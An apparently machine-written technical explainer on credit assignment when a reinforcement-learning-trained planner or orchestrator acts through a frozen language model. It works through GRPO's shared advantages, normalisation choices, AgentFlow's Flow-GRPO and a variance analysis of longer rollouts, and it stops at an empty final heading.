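# Credit assignment from a single final reward when a trained language model acts through a frozen one

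## A trained model that acts through a frozen one

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that whatever led to a high reward becomes more likely. Developers of large language models first used this method on single answers, such as a chat reply or a solution to a math problem. More recently, they have used it on agents, which work through a task over many turns by searching the web, running code and reading the results. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of this shift, estimates that agent tasks take from ten to more than a hundred turns.

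Many agents contain several language models, and sometimes only one of them is trained. That model, the trained component, writes a plan, an assignment, a piece of advice or a reusable instruction. A second model, the frozen executor, reads this text and does the work. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, never change. Often the only feedback is a single reward at the end, based on whether the task succeeded or failed. Credit assignment means working out how much each of the trained component's decisions contributed to that reward.

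*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the credit assignment problem to Marvin Minsky, who observed in 1961 that a single success rests on a vast number of internal decisions. For example, a program that learns chess from wins and losses has to divide the credit for one result among all the moves it made in the game.

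Recent work trains four kinds of component:

- A planner picks the next step and usually the tool for it, as in AgentFlow, the system that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use*, built.
- An orchestrator splits a task into parts and hands them to other models, sometimes to many at once. The best-documented industrial case, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), is Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.
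- An advisor adds guidance to the executor's prompt and leaves the actions to the executor, the design that Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, tested.
- A skill curator edits a library of short instruction files for the executor to use on later tasks. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOS*, trained one.

### Why developers freeze the executor

Leaving the executor, the model that does the work, untrained can limit performance. Asawa and colleagues compared training an advisor with training the executor itself on translation from Kalamang, a language with very little written material. The 7-billion-parameter executor scored 31.2 on a text-similarity scale before any training, 39.0 with a trained 3-billion-parameter advisor, and 42.4 when the researchers trained it directly. So a developer who has the executor's weights and can afford to train them may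 do better by training them.

The developer often does not have the model's weights. Many of the strongest commercial models are available only through an API, which takes in text and returns text but gives no access to weights or gradients. The only way to improve such a model from outside is to change its input.

The next reason is cost. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts at each task, and every attempt calls the executor. A small job with 200 examples, 20 passes and 8 attempts per example on each pass makes 32,000 calls, which Asawa and colleagues estimate would cost thousands of dollars with a leading model. They trained with cheaper executors and swapped in stronger ones afterwards. This works only because the trained component outputs ordinary text, which other models can also take as input. An advisor trained with GPT-4.1 mini as its executor raised the accuracy of the stronger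 GPT-5.2 on tax calculations from 67.2% to 85.6%, though on a test set of only 25 problems.

The orchestrator in *E3-Orch* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also remained beneficial with sets of executors introduced only at evaluation time, and Ouyang and colleagues found that their curator transferred to other executors. According to *EASE* (2026), however, good skill curation depends on the executor's behaviour, so a curator trained with one executor may work badly with another. *EASE* therefore trains one curator with several frozen executors and gives it a running summary of how the current one behaves.

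The last reason is stability. Training a network on a new task can erase older abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and freezing the network prevents this. Training two models at once can also be unstable, because each has to adapt to the other as it changes. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) gives training instability as one of two reasons for freezing the models under its orchestrator. The other is credit assignment, since when several models are learning, it is unclear which of them a failure should correct. The frozen models in that system are saved earlier versions of its own policy. "Frozen" therefore means only that training does not update the weights, and the executor may well be closely related to the model being trained.

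### A running example

A system that answers factual questions might be asked for the birth year of the architect who designed a certain town library. The trained component, a planner, makes four decisions. It requests the architect's name, then a biography, then a second source that confirms both the name and the year, and finally a written answer. After each decision, a frozen model carries it out with a search engine and returns the result. A checker grades only the final answer, returning 1 if it matches the correct year and 0 otherwise.

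A rollout $\tau$ is one complete attempt, from the first decision to the checker's verdict, and the verdict is the terminal reward $R$. A decision $a_t$ is the planner's whole output at turn $t$, usually many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The state $s_t$ is the question plus everything that has happened before the planner makes that decision. Part of the state may be hidden from the planner. For instance, if the executor has altered a file without reporting it, the transcript omits something that affects the outcome. Zhang therefore treats agent tasks as only partly observable. The example leaves this complication aside.

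The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a planner with weights $\theta$ produces decision $a$ in state $s$. Three further quantities describe how well things are going:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s], \qquad Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a], \qquad A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

Because the reward is 0 or 1, its expected value is the probability of success. The state value $V(s)$ is the probability of eventual success from state $s$ if the current planner continues. $Q(s,a)$ is that probability after the planner makes decision $a$ in state $s$. The true advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is how much the decision raises or lowers the probability of success compared with the planner's average decision in the same state.

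Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose the planner opens in one of two ways, each half the time. It tells the executor either to read the library's own history page or to search for well-known architects from the town. After the first instruction the executor returns the right name three times in four, and after the second only one time in four. With the right name in hand, the rollout succeeds with probability 0.9. With the wrong name the figure is 0.1, because the later search for a second source sometimes exposes the mistake. Then:

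- reading the history page has $Q = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$;
- searching for well-known architects has $Q = 0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.30$;
- the opening state has $V = 0.5 \times 0.70 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.50$.

The true advantages are therefore $+0.20$ and $-0.20$. Both depend on the executor as well as the planner. If the executor could find the right name after either instruction, the two openings would be equally good and both advantages would drop to zero, even if the planner's words stayed the same.

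### What the update touches

Training should make the history-page instruction more likely and the other one less likely. The standard tool is the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the expected reward fastest. To derive it, start with the probability that a given rollout happens. Write $e_t$ for whatever comes back after decision $t$, meaning the executor's text and any results from tools. The next state $s_{t+1}$ is $s_t$ with $a_t$ and $e_t$ added. For a rollout of $T$ decisions,

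$$P_\theta(\tau) = \rho(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(e_t \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Here $\rho(s_1)$ is the probability of drawing this task, and $p$ covers the frozen executor, its tools and its surroundings. A system with more frozen parts has more factors. Li and colleagues write the probability of an AgentFlow rollout as such a product, with one factor for the planner and others for the executor, a verifier that judges whether there is enough evidence, and a generator that writes the final answer.

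The quantity to increase is the expected reward $J(\theta)$, which is the sum of $P_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)$ over all possible rollouts. The derivation in OpenAI's *Spinning Up Documentation*, an introductory course, uses the fact that the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau) = \nabla_\theta \log \rho(s_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p(e_t \mid s_t, a_t).$$

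The first term and the last sum are zero, because $\theta$ appears in neither. Changing the planner's weights does not change how the executor responds to a given instruction in a given state. What remains is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R(\tau)\right].$$

This version multiplies every decision in a rollout by the same final reward. Two steps bring in the advantage. First, for a given state and decision, the average of $R$ is $Q(s_t,a_t)$, so $Q$ can replace $R$ without altering the expectation. Second, subtracting $V(s_t)$ also leaves the expectation alone. The probabilities of all possible decisions in a state must add up to one, so raising all of them at once is impossible, and any term that is the same for every decision averages out to nothing. The result is

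$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The update raises the log-probability of each decision in proportion to its advantage, and lowers it when the advantage is negative. The log-probability of a decision is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token in the decision gets the same weight. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, 1999) provided the theoretical basis for this approach. Its main new result was a form of the gradient that can be estimated with the help of an approximate advantage function. In practice, the true advantages of the planner's decisions are unknown and have to be estimated.

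Formally, the executor is part of the environment, like the search engine. Liu and colleagues say this explicitly for their orchestrator, and in the code of Asawa and colleagues the call to the executor is a step inside the environment. API access to the executor is therefore enough, because the update requires only samples of its output and no derivative through it.

The planner has to read the executor's replies before its next decision, so the two models' words often sit in one transcript. When they do, training code attaches a mask to the transcript, with a 1 for each token that the trained component wrote and a 0 for every other token, and only the tokens marked 1 contribute to the update. Without the mask, a success would also push the planner towards writing the executor's replies itself, including search results, which no term in the derivation calls for. The tokens marked 0 still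 count as input, because they are part of the state in which the planner makes its next decision.

The executor still affects learning. Its factor disappears from the gradient of the log-probability but stays in the expectation, so the executor helps determine which states the planner reaches and how often a sensible instruction leads to a final reward of 1.

### One verdict for several decisions

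In 100 runs of the library question, on average 50 rollouts open with the history page, and 35 of them succeed. The other 50 open with the search for well-known architects, and 15 of those succeed. So 15 of the 50 successes began with the worse decision, and 15 of the 50 failures began with the better one. Judging the opening by the final verdict would therefore be wrong 30% of the time, even though the two openings differ by 40 percentage points in their chance of success. When a decision changes the chance of success by only one or two percentage points, judging it by a single rollout is little better than guessing.

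The errors have several causes. In one example rollout, the chance of success starts at 0.50. The planner chooses the history page, which raises the chance to 0.70. The executor then happens to read the page correctly, which raises it to 0.90. The planner earned only the first gain. Had the executor misread the page, the chance would have dropped to 0.10, and the rollout would probably have failed even though the planner's decision was good. Later decisions also affect the reward, since a rollout can recover from a poor opening through a careful search for a second source, or fail after a good one because of a careless final instruction. Liu and colleagues likewise attribute differences in reward between rollouts to different earlier histories, different later decisions, and randomness in the executors. Kimi Team makes the corresponding point about the models under an orchestrator, where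 a correct final answer does not guarantee that each of them worked flawlessly and a wrong one does not mean that they all erred.

The formula with $R$ is still correct. It has the same expectation as the formula with $A$, so the undeserved credit and blame cancel over enough rollouts. But that can take many rollouts, and each one requires a full run of the executor. Li et al. and Asawa et al. both sampled eight attempts per task for each update, and eight rewards of 0 or 1 provide very little evidence about the individual decisions that led to them.

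## Giving every decision the same share of the outcome

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), one of the most popular training methods for language models, runs the same task several times, compares each rollout's reward with the group's average, and gives every decision in a rollout the same credit. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method for single answers to mathematics problems.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network alongside the policy to estimate the state value. That network is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train accurately when only the last token of an answer receives a reward. GRPO, a variant of PPO that needs fewer computing resources, replaces the second network with the average reward of several answers to the same question. A planner that makes four decisions then has one average for the whole task instead of a new estimate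 before each decision.

### From rewards to advantages

With a trained planner and a frozen executor, one round of GRPO goes like this:

1. The current planner attempts one task $G$ times, and the executor carries out its instructions each time.
2. A checker gives each rollout $i$ a reward $R_i$.
3. The training code subtracts the group's mean reward $\bar R$ from each $R_i$.
4. In the original version, it then divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group's rewards.
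5. It attaches the resulting number to every token that the planner wrote in that rollout, and changes the weights to make those tokens more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The group-relative advantage is therefore one of

$$\hat A_i = R_i - \bar R \qquad\text{or}\qquad \hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j - \bar R)^2}.$$

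Suppose eight rollouts of the library question produce three successes. The mean is 0.375, so each successful rollout gets $+0.625$ and each failed one gets $-0.375$. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} \approx 0.484$, and dividing by it gives about $+1.29$ and $-0.77$. Either way the eight advantages add up to zero. (Had all eight rollouts ended the same way, every advantage would be zero and the group would teach the planner nothing.)

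Broadcast credit assigns this one number to every decision in a rollout. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) classifies it as a trajectory-level estimator, unlike turn-level estimators, which use a state value to compute a separate advantage for each turn.

Broadcast credit can still separate good decisions from bad ones, because different rollouts contain different decisions. Suppose four of the eight rollouts opened with the library's history page and two of them succeeded, while the other four opened with the search for well-known architects and one succeeded. Without division, the total credit is $2 \times 0.625 - 2 \times 0.375 = +0.50$ for the history page and $0.625 - 3 \times 0.375 = -0.50$ for the search. The better opening receives more credit, even though half of the rollouts that used it received a penalty.

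GRPO also limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the weights. For each token, the code computes the ratio $\rho$ of its probability under the new weights to its probability when the planner wrote it. Clipping means that once $\rho$ is more than a set fraction $\epsilon$ above 1 for a positive advantage, or below 1 for a negative one, moving it further no longer increases the objective. A separate penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a fixed reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. At the first update after sampling, $\rho$ equals 1 and clipping has no effect, so the mathematics below omits both clipping and the penalty.

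### Why shared credit is right on average

The group mean includes the reward of the very rollout that it is there to judge. To see what this does, let $b_i$ be the mean reward of the other $G-1$ rollouts. A line of algebra, which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, set out, gives

$$R_i - \bar R = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i).$$

The other rollouts are independent attempts, so $b_i$ contains no information about what the planner did in rollout $i$. Subtracting it leaves the expected gradient alone, for the same reason that subtracting $V(s_t)$ did. It follows that, for a given task,

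$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})\,(R_i - \bar R)\right] = \frac{G-1}{G}\,\nabla_\theta J.$$

With eight rollouts, the factor is 7/8. It shortens every step equally, so a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) derives the same factor by averaging over the possible numbers of successes in a group, and *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) derives the equivalent result for agents that act over many turns. Some developers use $b_i$ directly, which is called leave-one-out. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, reports that this makes only a modest difference in practice, as expected from the algebra.

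For the opening decision, this works out neatly. The true advantages were $+0.20$ and $-0.20$, and the average broadcast credit is 7/8 of each, or $\pm 0.175$. Later decisions are stranger. The average credit for decision $a_t$ in state $s_t$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_i - \bar R \mid s_t, a_t] = \frac{G-1}{G}\Big(A(s_t,a_t) + V(s_t) - V(s_1)\Big).$$

The credit each decision receives includes its true advantage, but also $V(s_t) - V(s_1)$, the change in the rollout's expected final reward before the planner made that decision.

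The example can be extended with two routes that the planner takes equally often once it has the right name. On the careful route, it works through all four decisions and succeeds with probability 0.95. On the shortcut, it asks for the written answer straight away, leaves the executor to supply the birth year from memory, and succeeds with probability 0.85. The state value is still 0.90, so the true advantages are $+0.05$ for the careful route and $-0.05$ for the shortcut. The task as a whole still succeeds half the time, so broadcast credit averages $\tfrac{7}{8}(0.95 - 0.50) \approx +0.39$ for the careful route and $\tfrac{7}{8}(0.85 - 0.50) \approx +0.31$ for the shortcut.

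So the shortcut earns a reward although it is the worse choice. But the planner cannot make both choices more likely at once, and the careful route is reinforced more strongly, so it gains probability at the shortcut's expense. Both choices benefit from the luck of already having the right name, and the effect of that luck cancels out on average. In any single group it adds noise, and the noise increases with longer rollouts.

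### What the two divisions change

Everything so far applies to the version that only subtracts the mean. Common implementations also divide by the standard deviation and by some measure of length, and the two divisions have quite different effects.

Dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of a group's rewards changes how much each task counts. Bay and Yearick show that when rewards are 0 or 1, a group's update is proportional to the average log-probability gradient of its successful rollouts minus that of its failed ones. This difference is multiplied by $\sigma^2$ without the division and by $\sigma$ with it. A group with four successes out of eight has $\sigma = 0.5$, and a group with one success out of eight has $\sigma \approx 0.33$. The first group's multiplier is therefore about 2.3 times the second's without the division and about 1.5 times with it.

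On any one task, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards leaves the average direction of the update unchanged. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, prove that GRPO with binary rewards maximises an increasing function of the success rate $p$, close to $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, while the plain policy gradient maximises $p$ itself, so both favour the same policies when there is only one task. When one model is trained on many tasks, the division matters because it gives more weight to tasks the model nearly always or nearly never solves. On Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that very easy and very hard problems account for 13.9% of the training signal without the division and 24.7% with it.

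Researchers disagree about whether that is a defect. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats it as a bias and removes the division. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that removing it gives less weight to questions with only a few correct answers, from which a model might learn the most. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer one scaling to the other.

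The reassurance about direction depends on the reward being 0 or 1. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models learned to state probabilities for uncertain events and received a graded score. The division made them overconfident, and training without it produced well-calibrated predictions. A developer who replaces the pass-or-fail checker with a graded one should therefore reconsider the division.

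Length matters more for a planner. The original GRPO objective divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, and the natural counterpart for an agent is to divide by the number of turns, $T_i$. Each decision in a shorter rollout then gets more credit for a success and more blame for a failure. If every rollout had the same length, this would only rescale the update. When lengths vary, the planner in effect learns to maximise $(R - b)/T$ instead of $R$, where $b$ is the success rate of the other rollouts.

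Dividing credit by the number of decisions can reverse a preference. In the extended example, the careful route takes four decisions and the shortcut takes two, so dividing their average credits gives about $+0.10$ for the careful route and $+0.15$ for the shortcut. The update now favours the shortcut, which fails three times as often. The advantage of already having the right name cancelled out when both choices received it equally, but after the division the shorter route receives a larger share of it.

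It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* used a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems to compare GRPO with a version that drops both divisions. Without the divisions, wrong answers became substantially shorter and accuracy did not fall. But *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) tried the same change on agents that search for information over many turns and found no clear gain.

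### AgentFlow: one trained planner among frozen models

AgentFlow, a system by Li and colleagues, trains only its planner and keeps its executor, verifier and generator frozen. All four start as the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and share a written memory of the steps so far. At each turn, the planner reads the question and the memory, sets a sub-goal and chooses one of five tools, such as a web search or a Python interpreter. The executor then writes and runs the command, and the verifier decides whether to continue. After the last turn, the generator writes the final answer.

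The training method, Flow-GRPO, is GRPO with broadcast credit and both kinds of division:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigg[\sum_{i,t,j}\frac{\ell_{i,t,j}}{G\,T_i\,|a_{i,t}|}\Bigg] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \ell_{i,t,j} = \min\big\{\rho_{i,t,j}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t,j},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big\}.$$

Here $\ell_{i,t,j}$ is the clipped contribution of token $j$ in decision $t$ of rollout $i$. The three divisors average these contributions over the $|a_{i,t}|$ tokens of a decision, then over the $T_i$ decisions of a rollout, then over the $G$ rollouts of a task. The advantage $\hat A_i$ is the version divided by the standard deviation. It has no turn index, so every decision in a rollout gets the same advantage, which is broadcast credit. The term with $\beta$ penalizes drift from the reference model.

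GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compares each final answer with the correct one and returns 1 or 0. Li and colleagues trained on batches of 32 questions with eight rollouts each, so every batch yields 256 scores. To save time, they limited rollouts to three turns in training but allowed ten in evaluation.

When three of eight rollouts succeed, the only decision in a one-turn success gets a weight of 1.29, while each decision in a three-turn success gets 0.43. The corresponding weights for failures are $-0.77$ and $-0.26$. The planner does not fully control these weights, because the frozen verifier determines when a rollout stops. Suppose two successful rollouts begin with the same decision, but the verifier stops one after a single turn and lets the other run to three. The first decision then gets three times as much credit in the shorter rollout. The cap on turns during training limits this distortion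 to a factor of three.

To isolate the effect of training, Li and colleagues changed only the planner. The averages below cover six benchmarks of search, general assistance and mathematics.

| Planner | Average accuracy (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 38.5 | – |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 44.3 | +5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to imitate GPT-4o's plans | 19.5 | −19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with Flow-GRPO | 55.7 | +17.2 |

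A small planner trained on outcomes did much better than a far larger one that had never trained inside the system. It is surprising that imitation failed, since GPT-4o's own plans worked better than the untrained planner's. Li and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between copying tokens and completing tasks, which they say leaves the planner unable to recover when a tool returns something unexpected. Their explanation is plausible, but the ablation does not test it separately.

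Some of the benchmarks are small. The AIME 2024 mathematics set has only 30 problems, so the rise from 16.7% to 40.0% means seven more problems solved. GPT-4o also judged the evaluation, so any consistent mistakes it makes would count in the planner's favour both times. Still, gains on all six benchmarks are hard to explain by chance or a lenient judge.

Training changed which tools the planner chose, and the direction of the change depended on the task. On 2Wiki, a set of questions that require several facts from Wikipedia, Google searches increased by 42 percentage points. On medical questions, they fell from 66.2% of tool calls to 10.9%, while Wikipedia searches rose from none to 59.8%. Broadcast credit should pick up a preference for one tool easily, because the preference appears in many rollouts and often at several turns of the same rollout. This gives training far more chances to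 distinguish its effect on success from noise than it has for a single crucial decision at one particular turn.

AgentFlow's rollouts were also short. In evaluation runs capped at three turns, it averaged 2.2 turns on 2Wiki and 1.6 on AIME. If training runs were similar, each reward covered only about two decisions. When Li and colleagues raised the cap to ten, accuracy improved, and the average number of turns on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, reached 5.4. So what the planner learned was useful in longer runs, but training never divided one reward among more than three decisions.

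### What AgentFlow's two theorems establish

Li and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for Flow-GRPO. They describe it as turning a multi-turn problem into a series of single-turn updates, and their first theorem states that the two are mathematically equivalent.

Because the rollouts in a group are independent, the group's average has the same expected value as a single rollout. The proof then rewrites the average over that rollout's turns as an average over the states the planner visits. This leaves a single-turn objective at each state, consisting of a decision, its tokens and an advantage.

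This is correct, but it only rearranges a sum. The proof doesn't depend on where the advantage came from, so if a coin toss replaced each rollout's advantage, the two sides would still be equal, but the planner would learn nothing. The theorem is therefore no evidence that the signal identifies good turns. The single-turn problems are also not independent in the ordinary sense, because the reward for a decision at turn one still depends on everything the planner and the frozen models do at later turns. The proof also assumes a fixed number of turns, while AgentFlow's rollouts vary in length. The argument about the group mean justifies broadcast credit better, because it connects the update to the actual success rate.

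The second theorem promises steady improvement. It adapts a result from earlier work on trust regions, which are limits on how far a policy may move in one step. Writing "old" for the policy that produced the rollouts, the bound is

$$J(\theta) - J(\theta_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\, A_{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t)\right] - C\,\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi_\theta).$$

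If the new weights make the right-hand side positive, the success rate must rise. Li and colleagues conclude that Flow-GRPO guarantees improvement at every iteration.

The difficulty is that Flow-GRPO never computes the true advantage $A_{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t)$, which differs from one decision to the next. It uses $\hat A_i$, which is the same for every decision in the rollout. The penalties differ too. The bound penalizes moving away from the previous policy, whereas Flow-GRPO penalizes distance from a fixed reference model and uses clipping to limit each update.

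Part of this gap can be closed. Replacing the true advantage with the mean-centred reward $R_i - \bar R$ leaves the expected value of the first term on the right unchanged, apart from the factor $(G-1)/G$ and a constant that the new weights do not affect, because whatever all the decisions in a state have in common cancels out, as before. But this argument assumes the plain version, with one probability ratio for each whole decision. Flow-GRPO's division by the number of turns invalidates it, as the shortcut example showed, and its token-by-token ratios and clipping are further departures from the plain version. Even where the argument holds, the bound applies to an exact average over all possible rollouts, so an update based on eight rollouts per question can still make the planner worse.

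### Evidence on whether finer credit would do better

None of AgentFlow's ablations compares broadcast credit with a finer method. Li and colleagues varied the planner's training, the size of the models, the number of turns and the strength of the tools. They also show that AgentFlow improves steadily on AIME while ToRL, a competing method, stalls, which they attribute partly to stable credit assignment. But ToRL trains a single model to reason and run code, with no separate planner, verifier or memory, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of credit assignment. The 17.2-point gain shows that broadcast credit was good enough for rollouts of up to three turns, but not how much a finer method would have added. Others have still adopted Flow-GRPO, including *NEWTON* (2026), which uses it to train a planner for video generation.

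A shared advantage gives early choices about which model to use a training signal that is correct on average but very noisy. *Uno-Orchestra* (2026), which trains an orchestrator, overstates the problem by calling these choices "unsupervised". *SimpleTIR* (2025) points out that when a long rollout fails near the end, its sound early turns receive the same penalty as the final mistake, and the model learns to answer in a single turn instead. Shared credit may well speed up that shift, but perfect credit would not always prevent it, because continuing lowers the chance of success while the current policy handles later turns badly.

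*Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2025) applies broadcast credit to longer rollouts. Its method, Multi-Step GRPO (MS-GRPO), adds up all the rewards in an episode, compares the total with the totals of other episodes in the group, and credits every step with the result. The trained model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, chooses moves in two simple grid games itself, without a frozen executor.

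In Frozen Lake, where the player must reach a goal without falling through a hole, the average reward over eight training runs rose from $-0.16$ to 0.57. An untrained model with 72 billion parameters scored 0.38. In Snake, where the player earns a point per apple and loses three for a collision, the average rose from $-2.61$ to only $-1.49$. The Snake runs differed widely, with a standard deviation of 1.09, and the best scored 0.45. A small conventional network trained on Snake scored 4.58.

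Giving every move the same credit has a weakness that is visible in Snake, where rewards arrive during the episode, but would be hidden if the only reward came at the end. A snake that eats four apples and then hits a wall finishes with $4 - 3 = 1$ point, well above the average. MS-GRPO therefore makes every move in that episode more likely, including the one into the wall. A move cannot affect rewards that came before it, so their effect on its credit averages out over enough episodes, but until then they add noise. Penalties for badly formatted output also add noise, because a missing tag at one step lowers the credit of all the other steps.

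Dilkes and colleagues suspect that imprecise credit contributes to the inconsistent results, and list too little exploration as another likely cause, but their experiments do not separate the two. They did get some improvement by choosing which episodes to learn from. In Snake, generating 100 episodes and training on 25, favoring those furthest from the average, gave a final reward of $-0.72$, compared with $-1.00$ when they generated only 25 and used them all.

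Two papers directly compare shared credit with finer credit, though in models that act without a frozen executor. In *DeepSeekMath*, a 1.3-billion-parameter model did better on mathematics problems when trained by GRPO with a score for each reasoning step than with a score for the final answer alone. In *RewardFlow* (2026), agents trained with plain GRPO succeeded on 50.0% of tasks. Adding credit for individual actions, derived from a graph of the states the agent visits, raised this to 62.8%. When a separate judge model scored the actions instead, the best result was 48.4%. Finer credit can therefore help a good deal, but if the scores for individual actions are inaccurate, it can work no better than a single shared score.

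## Why the signal weakens as decisions multiply

A rollout's final reward depends on every decision in it and on a good deal of luck. In a longer rollout, each decision usually accounts for less of that reward, and the whole update becomes noisier.

### Splitting one reward into its causes

During a rollout, the chance of success goes from $V(s_1)$, the planner's success rate on the task, to the reward $R$, which is 1 or 0. The changes along the way therefore add up to $R - V(s_1)$.

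Every turn changes the chance twice. The planner's decision moves it from $V(s_t)$ to $Q(s_t,a_t)$, and this change is the true advantage. Then the executor and its tools reply, which moves it from $Q(s_t,a_t)$ to $V(s_{t+1})$. Call this second change the surprise, $B_t$. It is positive when the reply turns out better than average for that decision, and negative when it turns out worse. Counting $R$ as the value of the final state,

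$$R - V(s_1) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} A(s_t,a_t) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} B_t, \qquad B_t = V(s_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t).$$

*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) derives a more general version of this formula and calls the first sum skill and the second luck. It treats luck as the work of an imaginary agent, nature, that picks each next state. In a system with a frozen executor, the executor plays much of that role.

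In the library example, choosing the history page and getting the right name back each add 0.20 to the chance of success. The careful route then adds 0.05, and the remaining turns add the last 0.05 if they go well. These changes add up to $1 - 0.50$.

Each term in the formula averages zero given everything that happened before it. Advantages average zero over the decisions the planner might have made, and surprises average zero over the replies that might have come back. The earlier terms therefore give no hint of whether a later one will be above or below zero on average, which makes any two terms uncorrelated. The variances of uncorrelated terms add up, and a reward that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has variance $p(1-p)$. So, for a given task,

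$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}[A(s_t,a_t)^2] + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}[B_t^2] = p(1-p) \le \tfrac14.$$

The library question succeeds half the time, so its variance is the full 0.25:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's opening | 0.040 | 16% |
| Executor's first reply | 0.120 | 48% |
| Careful route or shortcut | 0.001 | 0.5% |
| Everything later | 0.089 | 35.5% |

Broadcast credit gives every decision the full $R - V(s_1)$, using the group mean as an estimate of $V(s_1)$. Each decision therefore receives its own term plus the terms of all the other decisions. The share of variation in a decision's credit that is unrelated to that decision is 84% for the opening and over 99% for the choice of route.

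More turns mean more terms, but their variances still add up to at most 1/4. If the planner's decisions account for half of that maximum and share it equally, the typical size of an advantage is 0.18 with four decisions, 0.08 with 20 and 0.035 with 100. Real tasks will not divide the total so evenly. A long task can still depend mainly on one choice, but that leaves even less of the variance for the others.

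### A small choice in a 20-turn task

Suppose a task takes 20 turns and succeeds half the time. At one turn, the planner picks one of two instructions with equal probability. The better one leads to success 55% of the time and the worse one 45%, so their true advantages are $+0.05$ and $-0.05$. This choice contributes 0.0025 to the reward's total variance of 0.25, or 1%. The other 99% comes from the other 19 decisions and from the surprises.

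Subtracting the average reward of 0.5 gives every successful rollout a credit of $+0.5$ and every failed one a credit of $-0.5$. The better instruction therefore gets negative credit in the 45% of its rollouts that fail. Its mean credit is $0.55 \times 0.5 - 0.45 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, with a standard deviation of about 0.5.

It takes about 400 rollouts to detect the difference between the two instructions. Each instruction will appear in roughly 200 of them, and the expected gap between their success rates is 10 percentage points, twice its standard error. About one in 44 samples of this size would still favour the worse instruction. In a single group of eight rollouts, the total credit favours the better instruction only 48% of the time, the worse one 26%, and neither 26%.

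For an even choice in a task that succeeds about half the time, the required number of rollouts is roughly one divided by the square of the advantage. An advantage of 0.02 requires about 2,500 rollouts, and 0.01 requires about 10,000.

Training can change the weights with less evidence than this, because each update is small and the errors partly cancel over many updates. Evidence also accumulates faster for choices that recur across tasks. With AgentFlow's batches of 256 rollouts, a choice that arose in every task would appear 400 times within two batches. A choice that matters for only one task would need 50 groups of eight rollouts on that task to reach 400, and few developers repeat a task that often.

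### How the noise in the whole update grows

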